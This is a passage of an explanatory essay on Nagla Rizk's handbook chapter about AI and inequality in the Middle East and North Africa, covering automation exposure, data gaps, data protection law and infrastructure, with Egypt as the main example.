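# Nagla Rizk's "Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East"

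## What is the chapter, and what does it argue?

"Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East: The Political Economy of Inclusion" is a book chapter by the economist Nagla Rizk about how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect inequality in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). Inclusion here means taking part in economic and political life and sharing in its gains, as distinct from growth in a country's total income. Rizk is a professor at the American University in Cairo and the founding director of its Access to Knowledge for Development Center, which studies the economics of technology and development. The biography for her talk *Women, AI and Work in the ME & Africa* (2025) lists her as a major contributor to Egypt's AI strategy and a member of the technical secretariat of its National Council for AI.

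Rizk's chapter is number 33 of 44 in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020), which brought together lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists. It belongs to "perspectives and approaches", one of the book's five parts, which starts with academic disciplines and then moves to places. C4E Journal, the handbook's online companion, lists it after Chinmayi Arun's chapter on the Global South and Danit Gal's on East Asia, and just before Andrea Renda's on Europe. In their *Editors' Preface* (2020), Dubber, Pasquale and Das explain that the regional chapters are meant to broaden the discussion geographically and culturally, and that they wanted freestanding, forward-looking essays that interested laypeople could follow. So it makes sense to read Rizk's chapter as an argued essay about where things were heading, written when AI had not yet had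 much measurable effect on the region's incomes.

Rizk presented the argument at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics on 23 May 2019, the editors dated their preface that August, and Oxford University Press published the book online on 9 July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The chapter is about the AI of that period. The handbook's index includes Sally, a credit card assistant from the Egyptian chatbot startup MerQ, and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Careem.

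This account of the chapter is based on Rizk's abstract for the Toronto talk, the handbook's index, a summary by Connor Wright of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Rizk's later talks and interviews.

### The thesis

In the Toronto abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East* (2019), Rizk concludes that AI "can concurrently serve to equalize and divide" and that there is a "gap in focus between the economic and the political". She also concludes that investment in technology will miss its goals unless someone develops both human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, and an enabling environment, meaning the laws, infrastructure, finance and institutions that let people use those skills.

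The claim that AI can both equalize and divide would fit almost any outcome without the word "concurrently" and the conditions that Rizk attaches. Wright (2021), in a summary that shares the chapter's title, says that AI can concentrate power in a few hands and also help smaller businesses enter the market. The same tool can do both. Suppose a cheap program forecasts demand. A two-person shop in Cairo benefits because it can now plan its stock as a chain store does. The chain, which holds ten years of sales records, gets much better forecasts from the program and may pull further ahead. Which effect is larger depends on who has the data, skills and connectivity, so Rizk spends much of the chapter on those.

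Rizk starts with the idea of a general-purpose technology, a term the index lists on the opening pages. Such a technology, like electricity, comes to be used across most of an economy and changes how other work gets done. Its benefits tend to come slowly and to depend on other changes. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rearranged the shop floor around them. If AI is similar, a government that builds data centers but neglects schools, courts and small firms will have only part of what it needs to benefit from AI.

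Rizk expanded on the abstract's brief remark about the economic and the political five years later in *Beyond Robots* (2024), a published conversation with the anthropologist Omer Shah. She says Arab governments have historically promoted economic freedoms rather than civil liberties, and have encouraged big technology companies more than small businesses. In her experience, political will exists, but mostly for the business side of AI and usually in favor of large firms that cooperate with the government. In *Data for Development with Nagla Rizk*, an Instant Coffee podcast from the London School of Economics, she says civil liberties have to advance alongside economic freedoms if AI is to represent everyone's voice.

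Shah, in the same conversation, is more pessimistic, worrying that AI encourages governments to treat every problem as a technical one, so that lasting political or social solutions never arrive. Rizk, by contrast, thinks policymakers could steer the technology toward inclusion if they chose to. If Shah is right, AI appeals to its buyers partly because it lets them neglect politics, and better advice will do little to change that.

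Rizk uses the term "technological determinism" for the belief that a country can invest in technology and everything else will follow. Her claim that this approach fails is the most testable of the three, because it implies what should happen when a country invests only in technology.

In 2024, when ChatGPT was in wide use, Rizk restated all three points almost unchanged. This suggests that the argument never depended much on the kind of AI in use. It also means that the thesis covers little that is specific to newer systems, such as their ability to do the work of graduates.

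### The region the thesis describes

Rizk notes that MENA countries differ in their natural and human resources. Wright contrasts the United Arab Emirates, which has a government minister for AI, with Mauritania, which lacks the means to develop AI systems. The countries share young populations. Before the chapter came out, Rizk told a workshop that a third of the Middle East's people were under 15 and another third under 29, according to Business Forward, a publication from the American University in Cairo. On the podcast, she said more than half were under 30, but added that this was a loose statistic.

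A young population is an advantage if it can find work. Rizk, Salem and Felsberger, in *Middle East and North Africa*, a survey of open data in the region, call its many young, educated citizens a key asset for digital economies, and Rizk dislikes the phrase "youth bulge" for making them sound like a burden. She prefers "a wealth of youth". But a great many of them have no job. These are the figures she gave for Egypt in March 2024:

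| Group in Egypt's labor force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Aged 15–24 | 17.1% |
| With advanced education | 22% |
| Women | 15.9% |

The middle row is surprising because people usually expect education to protect against unemployment, yet in Egypt the highly educated are out of work more often than the young in general. At the workshop, Rizk said this was because graduates cannot find jobs that call for their skills, and that many of the best then leave the country. This complicates reading her thesis as simply a call for more schooling. Wright, commenting on the chapter, concludes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of opportunity to use skills at work, more than a lack of education or digital literacy. The Egyptian figures seem to support that. They are also compatible with Rizk's chapter, which asks for both human capital and an enabling environment, but they suggest that the enabling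 environment matters more.

An unemployment rate covers only people who have no job and are looking for one, so the 15.9 percent rate for women excludes those who have given up looking or never started. Rizk says that the region has the world's lowest rate of female labor force participation, as well as the world's highest unemployment among women and young people, so the 15.9 percent figure does not show a large part of the gap between men and women.

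Informal work also makes the unemployment rate harder to interpret. This is paid work without a labor contract or social insurance, and official statistics often miss it. It includes work on farms and in private homes, and Rizk points out that established companies also employ some of their workers informally. A survey may well count someone who sells vegetables from a cart for a few hours a day as employed, so the unemployment rate can be low even when many people's work is insecure.

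This background is still current. In November 2025 the Economic Research Forum (2025), a network of economists who work on the region, put youth unemployment in the Arab countries at around 30 percent, and listed high informality, slow job creation and low participation by women among the structural problems. Youth unemployment in Egypt, the country Rizk knows best and draws on most often, is far from the worst in the region.

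### Growth that did not trickle down

Rizk's thesis depends heavily on the claim that the region's economic growth did not "trickle down" to poorer people. Trickle-down is the idea that growth benefits poorer people through jobs and spending, even if the rich gain first. Her main evidence against it is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and reached Egypt in January 2011. On the eve of the uprisings, she told the podcast, Egypt's economy was growing at 5.1 percent and Tunisia's at 3.5 percent. Someone who looked only at gross domestic product would have thought both countries were doing well. Rizk concludes that economists also need to look at income distribution, poverty and differences between places.

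Rizk also uses Egypt to test technological determinism. The state invested in a "technology backbone" in the 1990s, and growth later reached 7 percent in some years. According to Rizk, this growth also brought the extreme inequality that culminated in the uprising of January 2011.

Egypt's example can't show on its own that investment in technology widened inequality, because the government was also making other economic reforms. The handbook's index lists the same pages for the Arab Spring and trickle-down as for the International Monetary Fund and Egypt's Economic Reform and Structural Adjustment Program, the package of privatization, deregulation and budget cuts that the government began in 1991. Those reforms could have widened inequality without any investment in technology, and one country's history offers no way to separate the two effects. The uprising also had political causes, as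 Rizk's own complaint about civil liberties implies. The Egyptian case does support the more modest claim that a government can spend heavily on technology, get fast growth, and still leave large numbers of people with so little benefit that they revolt, which is probably enough for a warning about AI investment.

Other writers have since also linked inequality to unrest. In *Economic Injustice is Anchoring Itself in the Arab World*, Arafeh (2024) expects the region's inequalities to have profound consequences for growth, social cohesion and eventually political stability.

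### What the Gini coefficient measures

After discussing growth, Rizk turns to inequality and its most common measure, the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. One way to calculate it is to divide the average gap in income between any two people by twice the average income.

Suppose five people earn 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 pounds a month. The average gap across the ten possible pairs is 200 pounds, and the average income is 300. The Gini is the average gap divided by twice the average income, which here is 200 divided by 600, or about 0.33. If all five earned 300, the Gini would be zero because there would be no gaps. If one person earned all 1,500 pounds, the average gap would be 600 and the Gini would be 1.

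Suppose two towns both have those five incomes. In the first, anyone's child has a fair chance at the job that pays 500. In the second, that job always goes to an official's son, and a farm laborer's daughter always ends up with 100. Both towns have a Gini of 0.33, because the calculation uses only the incomes, not who receives them or why. The second town has far less equality of opportunity, which is roughly how independent people's prospects are of their family, sex, class or birthplace.

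The Gini also has a more practical problem. Statisticians usually calculate it from household surveys, dividing each household's income or spending among its members. An unemployed graduate who lives with parents of average means therefore counts as a person of average means. The graduate's wasted degree has no effect on the Gini, though it's the kind of grievance Rizk writes about.

So a country can have a moderate Gini and very unequal chances in life. Rizk describes the region's "extreme inequality" as having many layers, including education, health, employment, living conditions, active citizenship and digital access. Wright's summary adds religion and class. An unremarkable figure for income inequality would therefore not refute her claim, but a claim this broad is harder to check because no single number measures whether inequality across all those layers rose or fell.

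### The order of the argument

According to the page numbers in the handbook's index, Rizk opens with general-purpose technology (pages 625–26), then spends roughly eight pages on the region, covering its countries, the Arab Spring, the Gini coefficient, gender and internet access. She next discusses the four inputs that AI needs: data (636–38), law (639–40), infrastructure (640–42) and people (642–44). Near the end, she spends about three pages on the startups and programs that give her some hope (645–47).

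In the abstract, Rizk argues that AI may worsen existing inequality in MENA because AI systems need data, laws, infrastructure and skilled people, and the state of each in the region reflects that inequality. Rizk sees a way out through young entrepreneurs working from the ground up, with "a few hopeful signs" from national policies.

Rizk rightly says "may" in that argument, because poor inputs could also mean that a country gets very little AI. The larger danger would then be falling behind richer countries, while inequality at home stays much as it was. She made a stronger claim when she spoke about Egypt in June 2020 for the University of Ottawa's *Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Inequality in Egypt*, saying that every component of an AI system, whether data, algorithm or infrastructure, contains a trigger for greater inequality.

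## How could AI change who has work and who gains?

According to Wright's summary of Rizk's chapter, much of the workforce in many MENA countries has low or middling skills, and the jobs these workers held looked easiest to automate. Programs to retrain them had made little progress. Unemployment was already high, so a person who lost a job to a machine would have to compete for another with many people who had similar skills. Rizk expected these pressures to matter most in countries with many workers and little oil or gas income.

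Much of this argument depends on the weak job market. A packer whose job disappears can find other work, perhaps after a short course, if firms are short of staff, but otherwise even a good course may not lead to a job. Rizk was still worried about this in 2024, when she said in the *Beyond Robots* interview that Egypt needed more training because of "the anticipated job loss with the expansion in technology." The Economic Research Forum's *Artificial intelligence and the future of employment in MENA*, a column from June 2025, makes much the same case, naming Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as particularly vulnerable because they have so many low- and medium-skilled workers.

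The losses would also be uneven. Someone without a contract can lose a job overnight and get no severance pay. Informal workers often miss out on employer-funded training too, according to the Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* (2026). These conditions make losing a job worse for them but not more likely, since a chatbot can't do manual work such as pushing a vegetable cart.

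Automation threatens women's employment because women are concentrated in a few kinds of work. Giovannetti and Vivoli (2018), in an essay that C4E Journal's companion bibliography lists under Rizk's chapter, argue that low-skill jobs held by women are at the greatest risk of automation, because women outperform men at school but hold few of the technical jobs. If employers automate one occupation in which many women work, women lose a large part of the paid work open to them. In a region where few women work for pay, some who lose their jobs will probably stop looking for another.

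### The estimates of 2017

Chui and colleagues (2017), researchers at the consulting firm McKinsey, produced some of the best-known estimates of that period. They covered 46 countries with about 80 percent of the world's workers. According to the Future Skills Centre's summary of their article, *The countries most (and least) likely to be affected by automation*, they estimated that employers could automate about half of paid work activities worldwide by adapting existing technology, with the share ranging from 40 to 55 percent depending on the country.

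In the companion bibliography's summary of this article, Morocco and Egypt are "at much higher risk" than Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The entry is also starred, which according to C4E Journal means that Rizk included the article among the further readings at the end of her chapter. The star doesn't show whether her text cites the article or relies on its figures.

"Much higher" is also too strong. Job Market Monitor's *The Future of Work* (2017) gives these estimates of the share of work activities open to automation:

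| Country | Share open to automation |
|---|---|
| Kuwait | 41% |
| Bahrain, Saudi Arabia | 46% |
| United Arab Emirates | 47% |
| Egypt | 49% |
| Morocco | 50% |
| Qatar | 52% |

The estimates don't show that North Africa is consistently more at risk than the Gulf. Egypt's estimate is only three points above Saudi Arabia's, and the estimate for Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, is higher than those for Egypt and Morocco.

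They also leave out cost. Suppose a system that processes invoices costs $600 a month and does the work of one clerk. An employer in Dubai who pays that clerk $1,500 a month will be tempted to buy it, but one in Cairo who pays $200 will not, even though the system could do the job equally well there. Low wages therefore give workers some protection, but that protection weakens as software gets cheaper, since at $20 a month the Cairo employer would buy the system too.

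McKinsey's 2018 follow-up study, *Are Middle East workers ready for the impact of automation?*, fits this reasoning. It estimated that 45 percent of existing work across Egypt and five Gulf states could be automated. The share was 48 percent in Egypt and 41 percent in Saudi Arabia and Oman, according to The National's *Almost half of Middle East jobs could be automated, says study*. But McKinsey projected that the share of work that would actually disappear by 2030 was above the global average in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait. Higher wages are probably part of the reason.

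According to an earlier Economic Research Forum column, automation had displaced some workers but had not significantly eroded jobs in either rich or developing countries, so nothing on the scale of these projections had happened by then.

### Who is exposed to AI now?

The most detailed recent test of the labor argument is AlAzzawi and Hlasny's *How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI?* (2026), a paper for the Economic Research Forum's annual conference that cites Rizk's chapter. They took national labor surveys from Egypt (2018 and 2023), Jordan (2010 and 2016) and Tunisia (2014, 2022 and 2023) and scored each worker's occupation on three existing indices.

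Two of the indices measure exposure, meaning how much AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, for better or worse. Felten, Raj and Seamans built one in 2021 by comparing what AI applications could do with the abilities each job requires. Textile pressers scored lowest and telemarketers highest. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, built the other by having GPT-4 rate tasks. Its scores range from bricklayers at the low end to data entry clerks at the high end.

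Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built the third index, which measures complementarity, or how likely AI is to help workers rather than replace them. They considered, among other things, how much responsibility a job carries, how much it depends on talking to people, and how serious a mistake would be. Oral surgeons score highest, at 0.781, and hand cutters and trimmers score lowest, at 0.309.

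AlAzzawi and Hlasny combine exposure with complementarity, which they write as θ (theta), in one formula:

adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − lowest θ)]

Egyptian clerks in 2023 had an average exposure of 6.30 and a θ of 0.477. Subtracting the lowest θ, 0.309, leaves 0.168, so their adjusted exposure is 6.30 × 0.832, or 5.24. Professionals start higher, at 6.52, but their θ is 0.611, which brings them down to about 4.55. These are the averages for all of Egypt's main occupation groups that year:

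| Occupation group | Exposure | Complementarity (θ) | Adjusted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 6.30 | 0.48 | 5.24 |
| Technicians | 6.17 | 0.56 | 4.61 |
| Professionals | 6.52 | 0.61 | 4.55 |
| Service and sales workers | 6.03 | 0.56 | 4.53 |
| Elementary occupations | 5.54 | 0.51 | 4.42 |
| Managers | 6.48 | 0.63 | 4.38 |
| Machine operators | 5.72 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Skilled farm workers | 5.67 | 0.56 | 4.24 |
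| Craft workers | 5.68 | 0.57 | 4.18 |

The workers most exposed to AI are mostly not the ones the chapter expected. Elementary occupations, which include cleaners and porters, have the lowest raw exposure, and craft and farm workers have the lowest exposure after the adjustment. Clerks do fit the chapter's expectation, since much of their work is routine and needs only mid-level skills. But across all three countries, AlAzzawi and Hlasny find more exposure among people with higher education and among formal workers. Their abstract lists rural residents among those facing elevated risks of replacement, but their averages show lower exposure in rural areas than in towns and cities. In Egypt in 2023, the adjusted figures were 4.36 and 4.49.

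The reversal probably happened because the technology changed. In 2017, people thinking about automation had robots and routine factory work in mind, as well as software. Generative AI works mainly on text, images and code, which office workers use far more than bricklayers do.

AlAzzawi and Hlasny classed jobs as at higher risk of replacement if they had above-median exposure to AI and below-median complementarity with it. In 2023, 25 percent of employment in Egypt met both conditions. More jobs in Jordan were highly exposed, but AI would complement most of them. Tunisia had the smallest share at risk. Because the cutoffs are medians, Egypt's 25 percent is the share of jobs at higher risk relative to others, not a forecast of how many will disappear.

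The evidence better supports the chapter's expectation about women. Women had higher average exposure than men in the latest survey from each country. In Egypt, the gap seems to come from the jobs women hold, because sex makes no clear difference to the risk of replacement in the simpler of the study's two regressions, which accounts for occupation and industry.

The ILO's 2025 estimates for twelve Arab countries, which AlAzzawi and Hlasny also report, show a larger gap:

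| | All jobs | Women's jobs | Men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate | 2.2% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| AI could augment | 14.6% | 22.7% | 13.0% |

By these percentages, women hold about a sixth of all jobs in the twelve countries but nearly two fifths of the automatable ones. They also have more to gain if employers use AI to assist them. eTrade for all's list of the twelve countries includes Jordan and the Gulf states but not Egypt, Tunisia or Morocco, so the figures don't apply directly to the countries Rizk worried about most.

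The exposure scores may be too high or too low. They are based on descriptions of American jobs, while a clerk in a provincial Egyptian office may spend the day on paper files that no AI can read. Lack of electricity and internet access limits exposure further, particularly in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. But one index dates from 2021 and another relies on GPT-4, so both reflect AI much weaker than today's. The Jordanian data are also ten years old, which makes the comparison between countries unreliable.

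Workers exposed to AI may not lose their jobs, because a firm must first adopt AI and then decide whether to cut staff, keep them and produce more, or stop hiring. AlAzzawi and Hlasny measured only exposure, meaning which work AI could affect. The closest their paper comes to evidence of actual harm is a US study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which found that demand for early-career workers fell in occupations heavily exposed to generative AI.

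If something similar happens in Egypt, Rizk's conclusion could still hold, but it would need a different argument. Many graduates hope for office jobs with a contract, and graduates are already out of work more often than most. Those who fail to get such jobs may turn to informal work, where they would compete with people who have less schooling. AI could then reduce a street vendor's earnings without doing any part of the vendor's job. This is a guess, and testing it would take surveys that track the same people before and after their employers adopt AI.

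### Who gains within a country?

AI can change who gets the income from work even if total employment stays the same. When software takes over a task, the money once paid in wages goes to the software's owner, to the employer as profit, or to customers through lower prices. People who live mainly on wages get a share only if prices fall or they become productive enough to earn more.

Rizk is particularly concerned about data. In *Beyond Robots* she said that the state and large businesses keep data to themselves, which she calls "data lock", and that this makes it harder for new firms to enter a market and leads to further concentration. For example, a bank with millions of loan records can build a system to predict who will repay, but a startup with no records can't, however good its programmers are.

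The chapter also allows for the opposite effect, since AI may help smaller businesses reach a market. A potter in Cairo, for example, could use a translation program to answer buyers abroad and sell through an online marketplace. The potter gains customers who were out of reach before, and the marketplace takes a commission on each sale. The marketplace also learns what buyers want, which it can use to raise its fees or promote other sellers. How the two split the gain depends mostly on whether the potter could move to another marketplace.

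Since the chapter came out, cheap chatbots have strengthened the case that small firms can benefit from AI, because a shop no longer needs its own programmers to use it. But according to the Economic Research Forum's 2026 column, small and medium-sized firms may be unable to pay for data systems, advice or secure computing even where AI tools are cheap, so a large bank and a small retailer in the same country may have entirely different experiences of AI. This is plausible, but the column offers no figures on how many firms of each size use AI or what they earn from it. It calls for a regional observatory to publish comparable data on adoption by firms. Until someone collects such data, Rizk's claim about concentration within countries will rest mainly on economic reasoning.

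### Who gains between countries?

The evidence is better for the gap between countries, at least on spending. *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Arafeh, 2025) lists Gulf projects. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, in April 2024. A year later, the United States and the Emirates agreed to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest outside the United States. Saudi Arabia announced $14.9 billion of AI investments at a single conference in 2025, and its state-owned company Humain arranged to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's newest AI chips. By comparison, Jordan's banks set up a $388 million fund for young companies in many sectors, including AI.

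Arafeh expects the gap to widen through both capital and labor. Investors prefer places that already have data centers, reliable power and money, so early investment attracts more. Debt and tight budgets keep countries such as Egypt and Lebanon from competing. They can still import AI systems to improve health care or farming, but Arafeh expects the gains to be modest. On the labor side, the Gulf states can afford to retrain workers, while poorer governments mostly can't, and engineers and startups keep leaving these poorer countries for the Gulf.

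Arafeh warns that if robots or software replace low-wage and mid-level workers in the Gulf, the countries those workers come from could receive less in remittances (the money that migrants send home) and have more unemployed people. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in the Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait, so the high displacement that McKinsey projects there may well leave families in countries such as Egypt without an income.

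Arafeh calls the long-term effects uncertain, and also writes that 48.7 percent of labor activities in Egypt and 47 percent in the Emirates are at risk. Those numbers match the 2017 estimates, so they shouldn't count as new evidence about generative AI.

The Economic Research Forum column on the "two-speed AI economy" describes a region in which some countries adopt AI productively and pull ahead while others stay stuck in low-productivity work. Its main evidence is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labor policy, innovation, and regulation:

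| Country | Preparedness score |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0.58 |
| Jordan | 0.48 |
| Tunisia | 0.47 |
| Morocco | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.39 |

Saudi Arabia leads, but Jordan is about halfway between it and Egypt. According to the column, the region therefore doesn't split simply into the Gulf and everyone else. Jordan and Tunisia have many graduates with digital skills, Egypt and Morocco export outsourced services, and small firms and less connected regions within the Gulf may also fall behind. The column describes the main danger as "technological marginalisation", in which workers keep their jobs but investment and good careers go elsewhere. A poor country could then suffer from AI while hardly using it, a possibility the chapter's argument about displaced workers doesn't cover.

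Egypt looks badly placed because it has the lowest preparedness of the five countries and the highest share of at-risk jobs among the three that AlAzzawi and Hlasny compared. But the evidence for a widening regional gap is mostly about inputs, such as announced investments, which may never produce much income. Rizk's warning about spending on technology while neglecting people and institutions applies to Saudi Arabia as much as to Egypt. The effect of AI will also be hard to isolate in the next few years of data, because a war-related shock in 2026 has already put the region's economies on sharply different growth paths.

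## Why do data, law, infrastructure and skills matter so much to the argument?

Most AI systems find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. If a group of people is missing from the records, the system learns nothing about them and usually treats them as if they resembled the people who were recorded. That is why Rizk's later work returns to data more than to law, infrastructure or skills. Those three matter in their own right, but they also affect who is in the data.

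Rizk has two complaints about data in the region. Governments release too little of what they hold, and what they hold leaves out many poor people, rural people and informal workers. Solving one problem wouldn't solve the other. If a ministry published every table it has, a street vendor missing from those tables would still be uncounted.

### Access to data

According to Wright, state statistics offices hold most of the data on MENA's people, and young entrepreneurs can't use these data if they can't get access to them. Rizk and Schonwetter (2024) quote the chapter on this problem in *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology*. In the chapter, Rizk wrote that state data may be "politicized, filtered, incomplete, or censored", and that the rules and licenses for reusing them are cumbersome. These problems hurt new firms most, because they have no records of their own and need official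 figures, such as population and income by district.

On the Instant Coffee podcast, Rizk cited the 2015 Open Data Barometer, a survey that estimated that only 1.48 percent of data in the Arab world was open, meaning that anyone could obtain, use and republish it. Yet 71 percent of the government information surveyed was online. Much of the gap came from legal restrictions and awkward formats. Until recently, for example, Egypt's statistics agency, CAPMAS, published many of its tables as PDF files, which people had to retype or convert before analyzing them. Software can now read such files easily, so the format matters less than it did, but legal restrictions and unpublished tables are still as much of a problem as before.

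Egypt has since adopted an open data policy, which took effect on 3 September 2025. The National Council for AI, whose technical secretariat includes Rizk, oversees it. Each government body must appoint an officer to identify and publish data, and a national website is to offer them in formats that software can read. But Masaar's *Egypt’s Open Data Policy*, a critique by an Egyptian digital rights group, lists serious gaps:

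- Egypt has no law on access to information, although Article 68 of its constitution calls for one, so a person whose request an agency refuses can't appeal to an independent body.
- CAPMAS keeps its legal monopoly on publishing official statistics, which dates from the 1960s.
- The policy exempts anything touching national security without defining the term, sets no ceiling on fees, and doesn't forbid exclusive deals with private companies.

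The last gap is directly relevant to Rizk's worry about concentration. If a ministry can sell one large firm privileged access to its data, the policy might not help startups.

Egypt nevertheless rose from 65th to 41st of 188 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index between 2024 and 2025, and from seventh to third in the region (International Science Council, 2026). The index measures how ready a government is to use AI, so it is weak evidence of whether a Cairo startup can get income figures by district.

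### Blindness, blur and myopia

Two of Rizk's three terms for poor-quality data are "data blindness" and "data blur". Data blindness is the complete absence of a group from the data, so policymakers don't see it. Data blur occurs when a group is in the data but averages obscure the detail. As Rizk put it in *Vulnerabilities Exposed*, a June 2020 essay, "aggregates cloud out granulations only revealed by disaggregation". Disaggregation means breaking a total down, for instance by sex or district.

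"Data myopia" is harder to define. Wright connects it with national data collection methods that capture only one segment of the population, so it overlaps with blindness. Rizk and Schonwetter, citing the chapter, describe looking at people from above through a "single-dimensional lens" that misses complicated realities. This is probably the same idea. Judging Egypt in 2010 by economic growth alone would be an example.

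A hypothetical province illustrates how these faults lead to bad policy. Seventy percent of its labor force lives in areas with internet access, where unemployment is 10 percent. The other 30 percent lives in areas without it, where unemployment is 30 percent. The true unemployment rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 16 percent. But the government collects its data online, so it records a rate of 10 percent.

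The government then uses an AI system to hand out places on a training program, one for each person it predicts is unemployed. The system has only seen connected areas, so it assumes that 10 percent of workers are unemployed everywhere. This is blindness. Now suppose a proper survey corrects the figure to 16 percent, but the statistics office publishes only the average for the province. This is blur, and the results are still poor:

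| | Connected areas | Offline areas |
|---|---|---|
| People actually unemployed | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Training places if the system assumes 10% everywhere | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Training places if the system assumes 16% everywhere | 112,000 | 48,000 |

With the wrong rate, the offline areas get one place for every three unemployed people. With the right average, they get about one for every two, while the connected areas get more places than they have unemployed people.

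Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A survey of every connected household would only confirm the 10 percent figure more precisely, whereas a few hundred well-chosen interviews in the offline areas would reveal the mistake. A human planner with the same figures could make the same error, but AI can make it worse in two ways. One system may serve a whole country, so the error spreads, and Rizk warns that bias grows as algorithms keep training themselves. In the invented province, most trainees in next year's records would come from connected areas, and a system trained on those records might estimate that demand was highest there.

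### Who missed out on pandemic relief?

Rizk's real example is from the spring of 2020, when school closures, a curfew and the collapse of tourism cut off many informal workers' earnings. Egypt's government offered them 500 pounds (about $30) a month for three months. According to Rizk, the payments targeted 2.5 million people out of roughly 20 million informal workers.

Applicants qualified only if their identity card listed "irregular work". A woman whose card listed "no work" was ineligible, even if she cleaned houses for cash. The application form listed jobs such as carpenter and welder but had no entry for cleaners, caretakers or domestic helpers, most of whom are women. Other kinds of support required a utility bill, which families in slums who borrowed their electricity didn't have. Divorced or separated women often had no bill either if the home was in an absent ex-partner's name.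 Takaful, a regular state program, targeted households with schoolchildren, so a childless woman living alone couldn't get it.

Some of the other obstacles had more to do with infrastructure and skills than with missing data. The government put the form online, although more than half of Egyptians had no internet access, and 26 percent of women and 14 percent of men couldn't read. It also encouraged people to collect payments with smart cards at cash machines, even though two thirds of people relied on cash. A representative of a civil society group told Rizk that only one of the 120 women it had served received the handout, but this figure comes from a single group.

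Better data would have helped some of these women, but probably not most of the 17.5 million workers outside the target. Paying all 2.5 million intended recipients would have cost 3.75 billion pounds, under 4 percent of the government's 100 billion pound pandemic fund, while the stock exchange was due to receive 20 percent. Researchers had already estimated that there were 20 million informal workers, so the small budget looks like the result of a political choice at least as much as a lack of data.

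Rizk said on the podcast that there was "nothing AI" about the case, but it matters to her argument because an automated system would have used the same identity cards and list of jobs. Such a system could have rejected applicants faster, and a cleaner would have had no clerk to plead with.

Her center has tried collecting data from the ground up instead. For a study of Cairo's Ring Road, a major highway, its researchers used mobile phones to photograph the informal stops where microbuses and tuk-tuks pick up passengers. They mapped part of a transport network that people had created because formal services didn't reach them, which shows that researchers can record informal life without expensive equipment. The study also used open, crowd-sourced and government data to score Cairo's roads on measures including safety and accessibility, and found that access was mostly poor.

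### Data protection and other laws

Data protection law sets out who may collect personal data, how they may use it, and what people can do if it is misused. Without such a law, large companies can collect as much data as they like, and people have no practical remedy if their data is misused. Poorer people probably lose most, because they can't easily hire a lawyer or turn down a platform that gives them work. In 2024, Rizk and Schonwetter reported that fewer than half of Arab countries had a data protection law, and that Tunisia, Lebanon and Morocco had weak, outdated laws that they struggled to apply.

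A law can also create inequality by costing too much to obey. Egypt's 2019 rules for ride-hailing apps required payments that small firms and their drivers couldn't afford, and local companies thought the government had written the rules for Uber and its largest competitors.

Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020 without consulting civil society and left the central bank outside its scope. The law had little effect for five years because it depended on detailed regulations. Observers expected these within six months of the law taking effect, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The government released them only on 25 December 2025, with an official date of 1 November, and companies had until about 1 November 2026 to comply.

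Under the new system, organizations need a license or permit to handle personal data, and further ones to send data abroad or film public places, according to Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026). Fees rise with the size of the database, and small databases get exemptions, so the government seems to have avoided the worst mistake of the ride-hailing rules. Delay may be a bigger problem for small firms than fees, because a startup living on its founders' savings may not survive a wait that a bank could. Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), published a week before the deadline, found that the law, the regulations and the regulator's own guidelines differ over the 90-day limit for deciding on applications.

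On paper, the Gulf is ahead of Egypt in law. All six Gulf states have some form of data protection rules, but Albous and Anouze (2025), in *From Vision to Validation*, judge that only those of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come close to the European Union's. Few of the Gulf's many documents on governing AI are legally binding. So the Gulf's lead in law is much less clear than its lead in money and equipment.

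### Internet access and computing power

A poor internet connection harms people both by keeping them from using online services and by leaving fewer records of them for AI systems to learn from. In the invented province, lack of internet access caused the data blindness.

Wright and Rizk differ on how common the problem is. Wright writes that most people in the region's countries have internet access and know how to use it, whereas Rizk put more than half of Egyptians offline in 2020. Both could be right if other countries were better connected than Egypt, because a regional average would then hide the Egyptian problem. The Gulf is well connected. In the 2024 index of digital development that Albous and Anouze cite, the six Gulf states scored between 91.7 and 100, against an average of 74.8 for 170 economies.

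Firms also need computing power, which most small ones rent from cloud companies. Wright lists unaffordable cloud services among the things that hold entrepreneurs back. A falling local currency can make these services even less affordable. Suppose a Cairo startup earns Egyptian pounds but pays $1,000 a month for computing. If the dollar rises from 30 pounds to 50, its monthly bill rises from 30,000 pounds to 50,000 for the same amount of computing. A competitor that earns dollars from customers abroad is barely affected. Rizk mentioned in 2024 that Egypt was investing in a very large data center, but this would not help villages without an internet connection, and would help startups only if they could afford to use it.

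A survey from the Gulf seems to challenge Rizk's view that investment in technology fails without investment in people, though more on adoption than on inclusion. Albous and Anouze surveyed 203 mid-level and senior government employees and found that technical infrastructure and clear orders from above had the strongest influence on whether AI projects succeeded. The organization's readiness mattered less in the early stages. But these were officials' own assessments of projects in rich states that can hire the skills they lack from abroad, and Albous and Anouze describe the resulting uptake as "rapid but uneven". The finding bears less on inclusion because a ministry can get a chatbot running without making access to services more equal.

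### Skills

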